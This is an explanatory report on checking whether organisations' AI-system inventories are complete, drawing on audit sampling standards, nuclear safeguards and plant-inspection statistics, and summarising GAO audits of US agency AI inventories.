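# Checking whether an inventory of AI systems is complete by sampling what is actually running

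## What a complete inventory means and why the list cannot prove it

An AI inventory is an organisation's own list of the artificial intelligence systems it develops or uses. It is usually a table or small database with one row per system and columns for what the system does, who is responsible for it, who supplied it and what data goes into it. A registry, by contrast, is kept by a public authority, and other parties must report to it. These terms are used loosely, and several of the documents discussed below call an organisation's internal list a "register".

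Organisations usually keep an inventory of AI systems for practical reasons. The Australian Government's *AI systems register*, a page of guidance for organisations, mentions that staff can check whether a suitable tool already exists before they buy another, and that auditors get a clear answer when they ask what is in use. The Advancing American AI Act and a 2020 executive order require most US federal agencies to make an inventory every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, collects the results. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires even an agency that uses no AI to post a notice saying so.

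The combined list for 2025 held about 3,600 entries, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology. This total differs from the number of AI systems the US government runs because roughly 9% of the entries describe uses that agencies had already retired, others describe projects still in development, and the list omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The list alone also doesn't show how much of the increase came from agencies using more AI and how much came from agencies reporting more of what they already had.

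### What counts as one system

An organisation has to decide what counts as one AI system before it can ask whether its list is complete. Suppose a company rents one chatbot model from one supplier. The personnel department uses it to answer questions about leave, legal to summarise contracts, finance to write spreadsheet code, and customer service to draft replies. The first three use the supplier's own chat program. Customer service has built a separate tool on the same model, with 25 agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), one for each product line.

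| Unit of count | Number | What makes two things separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | a different underlying model |
| Application | 2 | a different program |
| Use case | 4 | a different purpose |
| Agent | 25 | a different set of tasks and permissions |
| Installed copy | 600 | a different laptop |

Suppose the inventory omits the personnel department's use, which involves 40 of the 600 laptops. That single omission means the inventory is missing none of the models, a quarter of the use cases, and one in fifteen of the installed copies.

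Existing rules count different units. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), a proposed technical standard, treats two deployments of one model for different purposes as two systems, which gives four entries here. OMB also counts use cases, but lets an agency report any of twenty common ones once, however many offices share it, unless the use is high-impact. Drafting documents is one of the twenty, so if all four departments used the chatbot only for first drafts, they could share one entry.

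The US Army has had a similar problem with hardware. *Build readiness through auditing success* (Heflin, DeBenedetto and Scarlett, 2020) describes equipment made up of several pieces, where each piece has a data plate with a serial number but the whole has none. An auditor who reads the plate on one piece still has to work out which entry in the property record should cover it. Similarly, an auditor who finds a program that sends requests to a chatbot model can't tell which inventory row would match it unless the unit of count is fixed.

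### Completeness, accuracy and the direction of a test

An inventory is complete if it lists every system the listing rule covers, and accurate if its entries are correct. If a company has thirty AI systems and its inventory lists only ten of them, all correctly, the inventory is accurate but incomplete. If the inventory lists all thirty but half the entries name a supplier the company dropped last year, it is complete but inaccurate.

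In practice, an incorrect record can look like a missing one. Heflin and colleagues count wrong serial numbers among the Army's greatest challenges in these audits. If an auditor copies the number off a vehicle and can't find it in the records, the cause may be a typing error rather than a vehicle missing from the records. Software products change names more often than vehicles do, so a test of an AI inventory needs a rule for near matches.

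Financial auditors have an established test for each kind of fault. In the textbook chapter *Substantive procedures*, an auditor called Peter visits a manufacturer that keeps a register of its plant, vehicles and computers. To test whether the registered assets exist, Peter selects entries in the register and looks for the assets on the site. To test whether the register is complete, he selects assets on the site and looks for them in the register. The Army calls these procedures "book-to-floor" and "floor-to-book".

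Sampling from the list can reveal phantom entries, which are listed but are not running systems that belong there. It cannot reveal omissions, which are running systems that should be listed but aren't. Because omissions are not on the list, the probability of drawing one is exactly zero, even if the auditor checks every entry.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Paragraph 17 of its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and that a suitable plan means "selecting from a source in which the omitted items are included". In the standard's two examples, the auditor looks for unrecorded debts by sampling later payments, and for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents. A company that forgot to record a purchase in December, for instance,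 will probably still pay for it in January. The business produces both sources for other purposes, so an item can appear in them even if nobody listed it.

Nobody can walk through an office and see which programs call on a model, as they could walk a shop floor and see what is there. The checker has to rely on invoices and network logs instead, much as an auditor relies on shipping documents. The PCAOB points out in paragraph 11 (an amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026) that an auditor can have the right document and fail to recognise what is wrong with it, in which case examining every document would not help either. For example, an invoice for an "analytics suite" may well cover a product with a model inside, and a checker could read it without realising that.

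The result also depends on who controls the auditor's route. Fifteen business days before a visit, Army units learn which listed assets the auditors want to see, and escorts lead the auditors to them. For the completeness test, Heflin and colleagues write that the auditors instead pick assets at random in the units' areas, and the units have five working days to produce the papers. If a unit knew the choice in advance, it could add a missing entry before the auditors checked. If the escorts decided which sheds to open, the test would cover only those sheds.

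### The same problem in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors learned the hard way that a correct list may not be complete. States that have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that it stays in peaceful use. A declaration is correct if the declared material is what and where the state says it is, and complete if there is no undeclared material.

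Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of the system, described its old weakness in the Bulletin of the IAEA (2003). The agency had the right and the duty to cover all nuclear material in a country, but it verified only that a state's first report was correct and then checked the declared locations one by one, tacitly assuming the report was complete. In auditors' terms, the inspectors worked from book to floor. The discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s showed that this assumption was unreliable.

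In 1991 the IAEA began to test completeness directly, first with South Africa's initial report and then with North Korea's. Inspectors read facilities' operating histories, compared the declarations with other information they had, and investigated inconsistencies. South Africa co-operated throughout the process, which was long but eventually succeeded. North Korea stopped co-operating when problems surfaced, and in 2003 the IAEA still could not say whether the country's initial report had been complete. Testing completeness can require access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to provide.

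A reform programme led to the Additional Protocol in 1997. Under this supplementary agreement, states report on their whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and admit inspectors at short notice to any building on a nuclear site. Analysts compare the declaration with trade journals, satellite images and environmental samples, and check whether production, imports and stocks fit the declared programme. This accounting check has no close equivalent for AI because software, unlike uranium, can be copied without using up a material that inspectors could trace.

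Completeness has remained much harder to establish. Of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities. For another 61 with an Additional Protocol in force, it could conclude this only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether the states had any undeclared material. The figures for 2025 were 75 and 63, according to an EU statement to the agency's board (2026). An unfinished evaluation does not imply wrongdoing, but almost three decades after the protocol was introduced, the agency affirms completeness for about two states in five.

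### Why an entry is missing

A system that falls under the listing rule but is not on the list is unregistered, whatever the reason. How one would find it depends a good deal on why it is missing.

Often nobody responsible for the inventory knew the system existed. An employee opens an account with a chatbot service, or a supplier adds an AI feature to a program the office bought years ago. AI that people use inside an organisation without its approval or knowledge is called shadow AI. Since nobody has tried to hide such a system, an ordinary search of invoices or network logs has a fair chance of finding it.

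In other cases people know the software well but do not think of it as AI, or do not think the rule covers it. The twenty common uses that OMB lists include unlocking a phone with one's face, sorting incoming email and planning a route with a map application. Few officials would think to report their phone's lock screen. To address this, OMB counts AI embedded in other software and tells agencies to lean towards reporting when in doubt. The Australian Government also wants embedded features on the list. Such a broad rule means more systems belong on the list, so more can be missing from it. A search will find systems of this sort only if the searcher recognises them as AI that the rule covers, even though their users did not.

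A system can also be missing because someone who knows it belongs on the list keeps it off. OMB expressly forbids agencies from withholding an entry from the public to conceal inefficiency, a violation of the law or an administrative error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. Someone who wants to hide a system can also pay for it from another budget or run it over another network, so evidence that this person controls is worth little here.

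The gap seldom shows which of these happened. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, was in its 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's inventory for 2024. The two lists don't indicate whether the bureau had stopped using the service, decided that it fell outside the rule, or left it out for some other reason.

A lawfully exempt system is not an omission. OMB excludes AI that is part of a national security system and AI in the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department does not have to submit an inventory. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the research aims at a particular application for the agency, the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has approved its move into operations. A tester who finds an exempt system has to exclude it from the count, but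 also has to see the grounds for the exemption. Otherwise, anyone could hide a system by claiming it was exempt.

Agencies may leave an entry out of the public version of an inventory if releasing it would conflict with the law, but they still report it to OMB. A journalist who checks a system against the public list can therefore count it as missing even though it is on the full list.

### A signed claim of completeness

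Reilly tries to make completeness something an organisation has to state in writing. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It is one author's work in progress, dated 16 August 2026, and expires on 17 February 2027.

Most of the draft deals with tampering. The inventory becomes a log to which the operator can only add. Every entry contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the entry before it, and each day the operator lodges the latest fingerprint with an outside timestamping service. Anyone who later rewrites an old entry breaks the chain. This protects what went into the log and does nothing about what never did, as Reilly acknowledges. The draft therefore adds a Register Completeness Attestation, which the operator should sign and publish at least every quarter. It has to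 set out:

- the scope of the register: which legal entities, business units, technical environments and purchasing channels it covers
- how the operator looks for systems within that scope, and over what period
- the gaps the operator knows about
- how many active systems are registered
- which role in the organisation makes the statement

Suppose a company signs an attestation that its register covers the whole of its French subsidiary, that it finds systems by reviewing expenses, and that free tools are a known gap. If an auditor then finds an unregistered chatbot subscription on an expense claim from Lyon, that contradicts the attestation. A free chatbot in the same office would fall into the admitted gap, and a subscription in the German subsidiary would be out of scope. Without the attestation, the company could argue about whether any of the three belonged in the register.

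However, nothing in the procedure tests the claim from outside. The draft gives six steps for verifying a record: checking the signature, the chain, the entry's place in the log, the outside timestamp, any fields the operator has disclosed, and the later revisions. All six start from a record that is already in the register. An operator can issue a valid attestation even if it lists self-declaration as its only method of discovery. Operators also have an incentive to claim little, since a narrow scope and a long list of known gaps are hard to contradict.

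Reilly acknowledges in the draft that the attestation "does not detect the omission". Reilly advises anyone who relies on a register to compare it with independent signals: what the organisation pays suppliers, which outside addresses its network traffic goes to, and which applications its staff log in to. This is floor-to-book testing, but Reilly does not specify how many items to check or how many omissions would be too many.

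## What a random sample can show about missing entries

An auditor who picks items at random can work out exactly how many to check and what to conclude if all of them are on the list. Much of the arithmetic comes from inspectors of plant shipments and nuclear material, because they also look for something rare in a population that is often too large to examine in full.

The sampling frame is the set of things the auditor draws from, such as a year's invoices or a company's laptops. Suppose first that the frame contains every running AI system exactly once, and that the auditor always recognises an unregistered system on seeing it. Neither assumption is realistic, and later parts of this section drop both.

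### How many systems to check

Suppose a large organisation runs thousands of AI systems, and a fraction p of them, the missing share, are unregistered. If an auditor draws one system at random, it is on the inventory with probability 1 − p. If the auditor draws n systems, and there are so many that each draw hardly changes what is left, the chance that all n are on the inventory is

(1 − p)^n

With 5% of systems missing, ten checks all come back clean with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so ten clean checks say very little. The chance g of finding at least one unregistered system is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a chosen g:

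n = ln(1 − g) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If 5% of the running systems are missing from the inventory, an auditor needs to check 59 randomly chosen systems for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is missing. If 1% are missing, the auditor needs to check 299, or 459 for a 99% chance.

The number of systems to check hardly depends on the size of the organisation. The International Plant Protection Convention is a treaty under which countries set common rules for inspecting plants in trade, and its *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) lists sample sizes for different shipments. To have a 95% chance of detecting pests that infest 1% of the units, an inspector needs to check 258 units from a shipment of 1,000, 294 from one of 10,000 and 298 from one of 200,000. A rule such as "check 2% of everything" therefore gives very uneven results. If 1% of systems were missing from the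 inventory, an organisation with 1,000 systems would make 20 checks and find a missing one only about 18% of the time. One with 100,000 systems would make 2,000 checks and almost always find one.

In the formula, n is the number of AI systems in the sample, but a frame usually contains other things too. If one invoice in twenty is for an AI system, the auditor has to read about 6,000 invoices to reach 299 systems. A product with monthly bills is twelve times as likely to be drawn as one with an annual bill, unless the auditor merges the invoices for each product before drawing the sample.

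### What a clean sample means

An auditor who finds no missing systems in n checks can still calculate an upper limit on p, the share of running systems missing from the inventory. Setting (1 − p)^n, the probability of finding none, equal to 0.05 gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n once n is above about 30, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, p is below about 1% if 300 checks find nothing and below about 10% if 30 do.

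The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule appeared in the medical literature in 1975. It also notes that when the rule is used to label how common a side effect is, an event that no trial observed can appear more frequent than it is. Similarly, an inventory that passes 30 checks has a limit of 10% because the auditor checked so few systems, and it may be missing nothing.

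A small sample will probably find no missing systems, whether they are rare or nonexistent. If 1% of running systems are missing from the inventory, 20 random checks will find none of them 82% of the time. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* reports the same problem in a search for pieces of RNA that occur in liver tumours but not in healthy tissue. The healthy samples were often too few to show that a candidate was absent from healthy tissue in general. Under one of the study's criteria, applying the 3/n calculation reduced the number of candidates whose absence the data supported from 981 to 8.

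The 95% describes how often the procedure catches a problem. According to the IPPC, inspections at this level detect, on average, 95 out of 100 non-compliant shipments. An inventory that has passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being at least 99% complete, because that chance also depends on how common bad inventories were to begin with.

Suppose 100 organisations each have a random sample of 299 running systems checked against their inventory, and pass if every sampled system is listed. Each inventory is either complete or missing exactly 1% of systems. If 50 inventories are complete, those 50 organisations pass and so do two or three others by chance, so about 95% of those that pass have complete inventories. If only ten are complete, those ten pass along with four or five of the other 90, and the share falls to about 69%. A sample with no missing entries is therefore weaker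 evidence of a complete inventory when an auditor has good reason to expect gaps.

If the sample turns up unregistered systems, the upper limit on the share of running systems missing from the inventory rises. It is about 1.6% with one find in 300 checks and about 2.6% with three. Adding the systems the auditor found barely improves the inventory. With 5,000 running systems, three finds in 300 suggest about 50 missing entries, of which about 47 would still be missing after the correction.

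### Checks that overlook a system

An auditor may draw an unregistered system and fail to recognise it, as with the invoice for an "analytics suite" in the previous section. The detection chance d is the probability that a single check recognises an unregistered system when one is drawn. Each check therefore finds an unregistered system with probability dp instead of p, and the chance that a sample of n finds none becomes (1 − dp)^n.

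The IPPC tells inspectors that in general they should not assume a d of 100%, since pests can be hard to see and people make mistakes. Its formula gives these sample sizes for a 95% chance of a find:

| Detection chance (d) | 5% missing | 1% missing | 0.1% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.8 | 74 | 373 | 3,744 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 598 | 5,990 |

Halving the chance of detection roughly doubles the number of checks needed. The rule of three becomes 3/(nd), where n is the number of checks and d is the chance of detection. If someone who notices half of what is there makes 300 checks and finds nothing missing, that only puts the missing share below about 2%.

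The results of an audit don't reveal d, the chance that a checker recognises an AI system, because a check that misses a system gives the same result as a check where there is none. An auditor could estimate d by adding invoices for known AI products to the ones being checked. If the checkers recognise 20 out of 40, d is about 0.5 for products of that kind. However, the systems missing from an inventory may well be harder to recognise than the ones an auditor would think of using in the test.

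### Small organisations

The formula for large populations overestimates the number of checks needed at an organisation with 200 systems. If two of them (1%) are unregistered, the result is 299 checks, but fewer than 200 are enough because the auditor never checks the same system twice. Each registered system the auditor draws makes the unregistered ones a larger share of what remains.

After n checks, 200 − n systems are still unchecked. The first unregistered system is among them with probability (200 − n)/200. If it is, the second is also among them with probability (199 − n)/199. The auditor therefore misses both with probability

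(200 − n)/200 × (199 − n)/199

If two of the 200 systems are unregistered, the chance of missing both is 5.2% after 154 random checks and just under 5% after 155, so the auditor needs 155. If only one is unregistered, the chance of missing it after n checks is (200 − n)/200, which reaches 5% at 190 checks, and the auditor may as well check all 200. The IPPC's tables also give 155 and 190.

For more than a couple of missing systems the exact calculation (the hypergeometric distribution) becomes tedious by hand, and there is a convenient approximation. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses it to work out how many buildings inspectors would have to visit to find hidden AI chips. Suppose S unregistered systems are hidden among N, and the auditor makes k checks without repeats. Each hidden system comes up with probability k/N, and the auditor finds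 it with probability dk/N. If the S systems escape or fail to escape independently of each other, all of them escape with probability (1 − dk/N)^S. Setting this equal to 1 − g and solving for k gives

k = N[1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

For two unregistered systems among 200 and perfect detection, this comes to 155.3, which rounds up to 156, one more than the exact answer.

Nuclear inspectors use the same approximation. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, gives it as 1 − n/N = P^(1/m), where P is the chance that the sample contains no defective item and m is the number of defective items. Solved for n, this is Parshall's formula with d equal to 1. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr, two statisticians at the IAEA, tested the agency's approximate formula against the exact one. They found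 that the exact calculation needs either the same number of samples or up to three fewer in every case relevant to safeguards.

The inspectors choose m by working out how few items a state would have to falsify to get an amount of nuclear material that would matter. This is simple if every item contains the same amount. If the amounts vary, the number of falsified items is uncertain. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines this problem.

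AI systems vary far more than that. One unregistered system that decides benefit claims may matter more than fifty that help people draft emails. An auditor could therefore set S separately for each kind of system, perhaps at 1 for those that affect people's rights and at 20 for office tools. Setting S at 1 means checking nearly every system of that kind, which is feasible if there are few of them.

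The approximation fails when it gives a number of checks larger than the number of systems. With two unregistered systems among 200 and a d of 0.5, it gives 311. Even if the auditor checks all 200 once, the probability of missing both is 0.5 × 0.5, so the chance of finding at least one is only 75%. Parshall calculates that a single pass can meet a 95% target only if there are more than two hidden items at a d of 0.75, or more than four at a d of 0.5. With fewer hidden items, the auditor has to recheck systems. The example needs 2.21 passes, or about 442 checks, assuming a repeat check is as likely to succeed as the first.

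The IPPC's tables for small shipments can understate the number of checks needed here. To allow for imperfect detection, the user multiplies the number of infested units by the detection probability, d, rounds down, and treats the result as the number of units an inspector would be certain to recognise. Two systems that a checker recognises half the time then count as one that the checker always recognises, and the table gives a sample size of 190. If the checker has an independent 50% chance of recognising each system when checking it, 190 checks will find at least one only about 72% of the time.

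### Systems outside the frame

A sampling frame rarely contains every running AI system. Invoices omit free tools, and a scan of company laptops omits private phones. Coverage is the share of running AI systems that the frame contains, and therefore the share that a sample could reveal.

Suppose the frame covers 80% of an organisation's systems and 300 checks find nothing. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the systems in the frame could be unregistered, which is 0.8% of all systems. Nobody looked at the remaining 20%, and every one of them could be unregistered. The limit for the organisation as a whole is therefore 20.8%, or about 21%. With coverage c, the general formula is

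(1 − c) + c × 3/n

Ten times as many checks would lower the limit only from 20.8% to 20.1%. If the auditor instead kept to 300 checks but found another source that raised coverage to 95%, the limit would fall to about 6%. An auditor who has already done a few hundred checks will usually learn more by widening the frame than by adding checks.

A system is often outside the frame for the same reason that it is missing from the inventory. For example, a free chatbot account produces no invoice and never passes through the purchasing office that would have asked for an inventory entry. Assuming that everything outside the frame is unregistered may therefore not be unduly pessimistic.

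*Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, and they answer truthfully, burglary is at least rare there. One can be much less confident if only 10% have answered and they are simply those who chose to reply. A random 10% of a large city would show quite well whether burglary is rare, because the people who weren't asked would resemble the people who were.

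The formula also requires a value for c, which the frame does not provide. One way to estimate c is to compare how much several lists overlap, which a later section covers.

### Clusters, short runs and repeated misses

Unregistered systems tend to occur together, as when one team finds a useful tool and everyone in the office installs it. Suppose a company has 100 offices with 30 laptops each, and an unregistered program is on all 30 laptops in one office and nowhere else, or 1% of the company's laptops. If the auditor checks 300 laptops drawn at random from the whole company, the chance of finding the program is about 96%.

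It is cheaper to visit ten offices and check every laptop there, which also makes 300 checks. But if all 30 copies are in one office, the chance of choosing that office is only 10%. If the copies were in 30 different offices, the same ten visits would find at least one about 98% of the time. A reader therefore can't judge how good an audit was from its sample size alone.

The IPPC warns that clustering always makes detection less likely, though it considers the effect small in most plant inspections. If inspectors suspect clusters, it suggests dividing the shipment into parts and sampling from every part. In the example, checking three laptops in each of the 100 offices, again 300 checks in total, would be certain to find the program.

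Some systems run only briefly. If a program runs for one hour a day, an auditor who checks at one random moment has about a 4% chance of seeing it. Checking at random times on 30 different days raises this to about 72%. A log that records everything over the month would always contain it, so records that cover a period are much better than snapshots for finding such programs. But a tool that someone used for only two weeks of the year has only about a 12% chance of appearing in a log that covers one randomly chosen 30-day period. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any result of zero how thorough the methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. An audit report should likewise state which period it covers, because "running systems" has no fixed meaning otherwise.

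A low detection chance matters less if misses are independent, because repeated looks can make up for it. With a d of 0.5, five independent looks at the same system find it 97% of the time. But if half of the unregistered systems are obvious and the other half are disguised so well that nobody would recognise them, the average d is still 0.5, and looking at a disguised system five times is no better than looking once. Parshall expects misses at the same site to be correlated in this way and considers the figures for repeated visits optimistic.

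A blind spot that affects every check is worse. If there is an even chance that the auditor's list of AI suppliers omits the one supplier behind all the unregistered systems, half of such audits will miss all of those systems, however large the sample. Lu and colleagues cautiously assume by default that their measuring instruments have this kind of blind spot. Under that assumption, a larger sample can reach the target chance of detection only if the instrument's own chance of detecting the defects is above the target.

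An auditor can check many items with a quick method and a smaller number with a more sensitive one. For an AI inventory, the auditor might search 600 invoices for known supplier names, then ask users about 60 of the purchases. Asking users could reveal an AI product that the name search missed.

### False alarms

An auditor may also report a system as unregistered when it is listed under another name or lawfully exempt. Suppose this happens with 2% of the systems that are registered or exempt. In 300 checks of a complete inventory, the auditor would get about six false alarms, and the chance of getting none would be 0.2%. If 1% of the systems really were missing, about three of roughly nine alarms would be real.

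An auditor therefore has to investigate each alarm before counting it. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that nuclear inspectors do the same: they compare the operator's reported value for each item with their own measurement, and investigate the cause if the difference exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold saves work but lets more real discrepancies pass, which lowers d.

Automatic monitoring of many places can make such follow-up impossible. In Parshall's example, a detector that raises one alarm a day on each of 200,000 power lines produces about six million alarms a month. Showing that a detector is good enough is also hard. By the rule of three, a detector that goes 336 hours without a false alarm could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.9% an hour, or roughly six a month on every line.

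### When someone is hiding systems

So far the missing entries could all have been accidents. Someone who deliberately keeps a system off the list can weigh the benefit against the risk, and mathematicians analyse this choice as an inspection game. Suppose concealment brings a gain if the auditor finds nothing and costs a penalty if the auditor finds the system, and let q be the chance of detection. On average, concealment pays if (1 − q) × gain is larger than q × penalty, which is the same as

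q < gain / (gain + penalty)

Suppose a department saves €20,000 by avoiding a security review, and would face a penalty of €180,000 if the auditor found the system. The department breaks even if the chance of detection is 20,000/200,000, or 10%. A single hidden system has that chance if the auditor checks 20 of the organisation's 200 systems at random and recognises every system sampled. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 5% and concealment pays. The penalty would then have to rise to €380,000 to bring the department back to breaking even. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the same ratios of penalty to gain, nine and nineteen.

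Hiding several systems is riskier. If five of the 200 are hidden and the checkers recognize every hidden system they sample, the 20 checks have a 41% chance of finding at least one. If the department would save €100,000 in total and the penalty is still €180,000, hiding all five doesn't pay, because the chance of detection is above the threshold of about 36%.

A random sample can deter people from leaving systems unregistered even if it is far too small to show that an inventory is complete. If checks of 20 systems out of 200 find none unregistered, as many as 26 of the 200 could still be unregistered at the 95% confidence level.

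The calculation assumes that the person deciding knows the odds, cares only about the average outcome and bears the penalty personally. A manager whose department pays the fine may decide differently. An employee who has never heard of the inventory isn't weighing the risk of a penalty, so penalties won't prevent that kind of omission. Parshall argues that inspectors should base their target on what the evader believes about the risks and rewards.

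Expecting an audit may also change behaviour in other ways. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that auditors question AI developers about selected pieces of their work. They expect staff to take more care as a result, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. They have not yet tested whether their audits have this effect.

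Random selection helps because a department that wants to hide a system cannot predict which systems the auditor will examine. If the auditor always examines contracts above €50,000, the department can avoid examination by splitting a purchase into two contracts of €30,000. If the auditor instead draws 20 of 200 systems at random, each system has a 10% chance of being examined, even if the department knows the method.

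The organisation must not control the draw, though. Karamuk and colleagues calculate what happens if it can secretly draw several times and show only the result it likes best. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100, a single random draw misses all ten about 35% of the time. With five secret draws, the organisation gets at least one sample with no bad items 88% of the time.

To prevent this, they designed a protocol in which the organisation first publishes a digital fingerprint of every item, and several independent servers record when it did so. A public source that produces a new random number every three seconds then determines which items the organisation must reveal. The servers accept only one set of fingerprints under each agreed audit name, so the organisation cannot secretly start again. Any sampled item it cannot produce counts as a failure.

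The draw still covers only the fixed set. To test whether an inventory is complete, an organisation would have to fix both the inventory and the frame (the list to be sampled, such as its invoices) beforehand. The auditor would then use the random numbers to select invoices. The organisation could not add a missing entry to the inventory after learning which invoices had been drawn, but the auditor could not draw an invoice that the organisation had left out of the frame.

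### Choosing the sample by risk

Auditors often prefer to look where they expect trouble. The IPPC accepts this if the only aim is to find pests, and gives the example of a wet section of timber, which is more likely to contain nematodes (tiny worms). But such a sample can't support any statement of probability about the whole shipment. An auditor who picks 50 suspicious invoices and finds ten unregistered systems can't conclude that a fifth of all systems are unregistered. If the auditor finds none, the rule of three doesn't apply either, because the other invoices had no chance of selection.

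The auditor can give suspicious items a higher chance of selection and still estimate how many systems are unregistered, as long as every item has some chance and the auditor knows what it is. Suppose an organisation has 100 systems in departments with a poor record and 900 elsewhere. The auditor checks 50 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, and finds five unregistered systems in the first group and one in the second. Each one found in the first group represents two systems, because the auditor checked half of that group, and the one found in the second represents ten, because the auditor checked a tenth. The estimate is therefore 20 unregistered systems, or 2% of the 1,000. Dividing the six unregistered systems found by the 140 checked would have given 4.3%.

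This approach finds more unregistered systems for the same effort, but it gives less information about the places that seemed safe. If no unregistered systems had been found in either group, the 90 checks could still have missed as many as 27 among the 900.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for company accounts. An auditor estimates what fraction of the money in the books is misstated, using an AI system that predicts which transactions are wrong. Larger or more suspicious transactions are more likely to be sampled, and the calculation corrects for this at every step. Good predictions reduce the number of transactions the auditor has to check manually. The method stops using predictions to adjust the estimate if they turn out to be useless, and the stated confidence holds whether or not the predictions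 are good.

The method of Shekhar and colleagues also lets the auditor decide after each check whether to continue, which the simple formulas do not allow. Suppose 5% of an organisation's systems are missing from the inventory, and an auditor who finds one of them in a sample of 59 draws another 59 in the hope of finding none. A single sample has about a 5% chance of containing no missing systems, but the chance that at least one of five samples contains none is about 22%. The IPPC says it is unacceptable to repeat a correctly drawn sample to get a different result. Shekhar and colleagues compute a range for the misstated fraction after every check, and the stated probability is the chance that every one of these ranges contains the true value. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

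## What audits of government AI inventories have found

Government auditors in the United States and the Netherlands have examined AI inventories by comparing entries with the reporting rules, comparing one list with another, or asking about particular systems that seemed to be missing. They did not draw random samples of running systems, so their findings are better evidence of why systems are missing than of how many are.

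### Blank fields at 20 agencies

The broadest of these audits is *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. It covers 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, about 200 of which were already in operation. The other three reported none.

GAO compared the inventories with the federal instructions for preparing them. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use they reported, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some, for example, did not state a project's stage or whether the public could see the entry. Two inventories contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

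This comparison tests only the accuracy of the entries an agency has filed, so even the five agencies could have left systems out of their inventories. If an agency reported no AI, GAO had no entries to check for blanks.

GAO recommended that all 15 agencies supply the missing information. Agriculture, Commerce and Energy promised to do so by the end of 2024. Homeland Security sent GAO its next inventory in March 2024, and GAO found it still had gaps.

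### An agency that published no list

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which provides small firms with capital and advice, published no AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) compared the SBA's documents, an internal list and officials' accounts with the reporting rules.

In 2021 the SBA adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. GAO concluded that the tool was reportable, but SBA officials told GAO that from 2021 to 2023 the agency had believed it had nothing to report publicly. They explained that nobody had asked offices other than the chief information officer's about AI. In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for any part of the agency to submit its AI uses, and its internal list for that year had 21, at various stages of adoption.

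The SBA didn't publish that list either, although it had promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. The people responsible had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions. Without a published list, outsiders could not distinguish the SBA, which had 21 AI uses, from an agency with none.

The SBA's first public inventory appeared on 12 March 2026 and had seven entries. Officials said all seven were in early development and had no end users yet. The drop from 21 to seven partly reflects a pause on all AI that the agency ordered in March 2025. By then, according to officials, it had paused, decommissioned or never deployed each use on the older list. OMB's rules also cover uses retired within the past year, so some of the 21 may have belonged in the 2025 inventory, depending on when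 each one ended. GAO does not report whether any did.

GAO recommended that the SBA document its reporting procedures and specify who is responsible for them, and the agency agreed. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the SBA to carry out the recommendation and to send Congress a plan within 45 days of the law taking effect.

### The tax service's list

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses of AI in its internal inventory in June 2025, up from ten on its first public list in August 2022. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO auditors tested the quality of these entries and looked for missing systems.

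Much of the IRS's inventory is not public. The agency had marked 46 of its 126 AI uses as sensitive, ten as research exempt from public reporting, and nine as both. It could have published the other 61, but only 25 of them, about a fifth of the full inventory, appeared in the list that its parent department, the Treasury, released in January 2026. IRS officials said that the Treasury or the people in charge of the projects had held some of them back.

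To test quality, GAO looked for empty required fields, duplicate entries and contradictory dates. Where it had technical documents for a project, it also checked whether the entry named the right business units. It found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development, and at least a tenth left out a business unit that was involved. Benefits were missing partly because OMB's 2024 questions put purpose and benefit in a single field, which OMB has since split in two.

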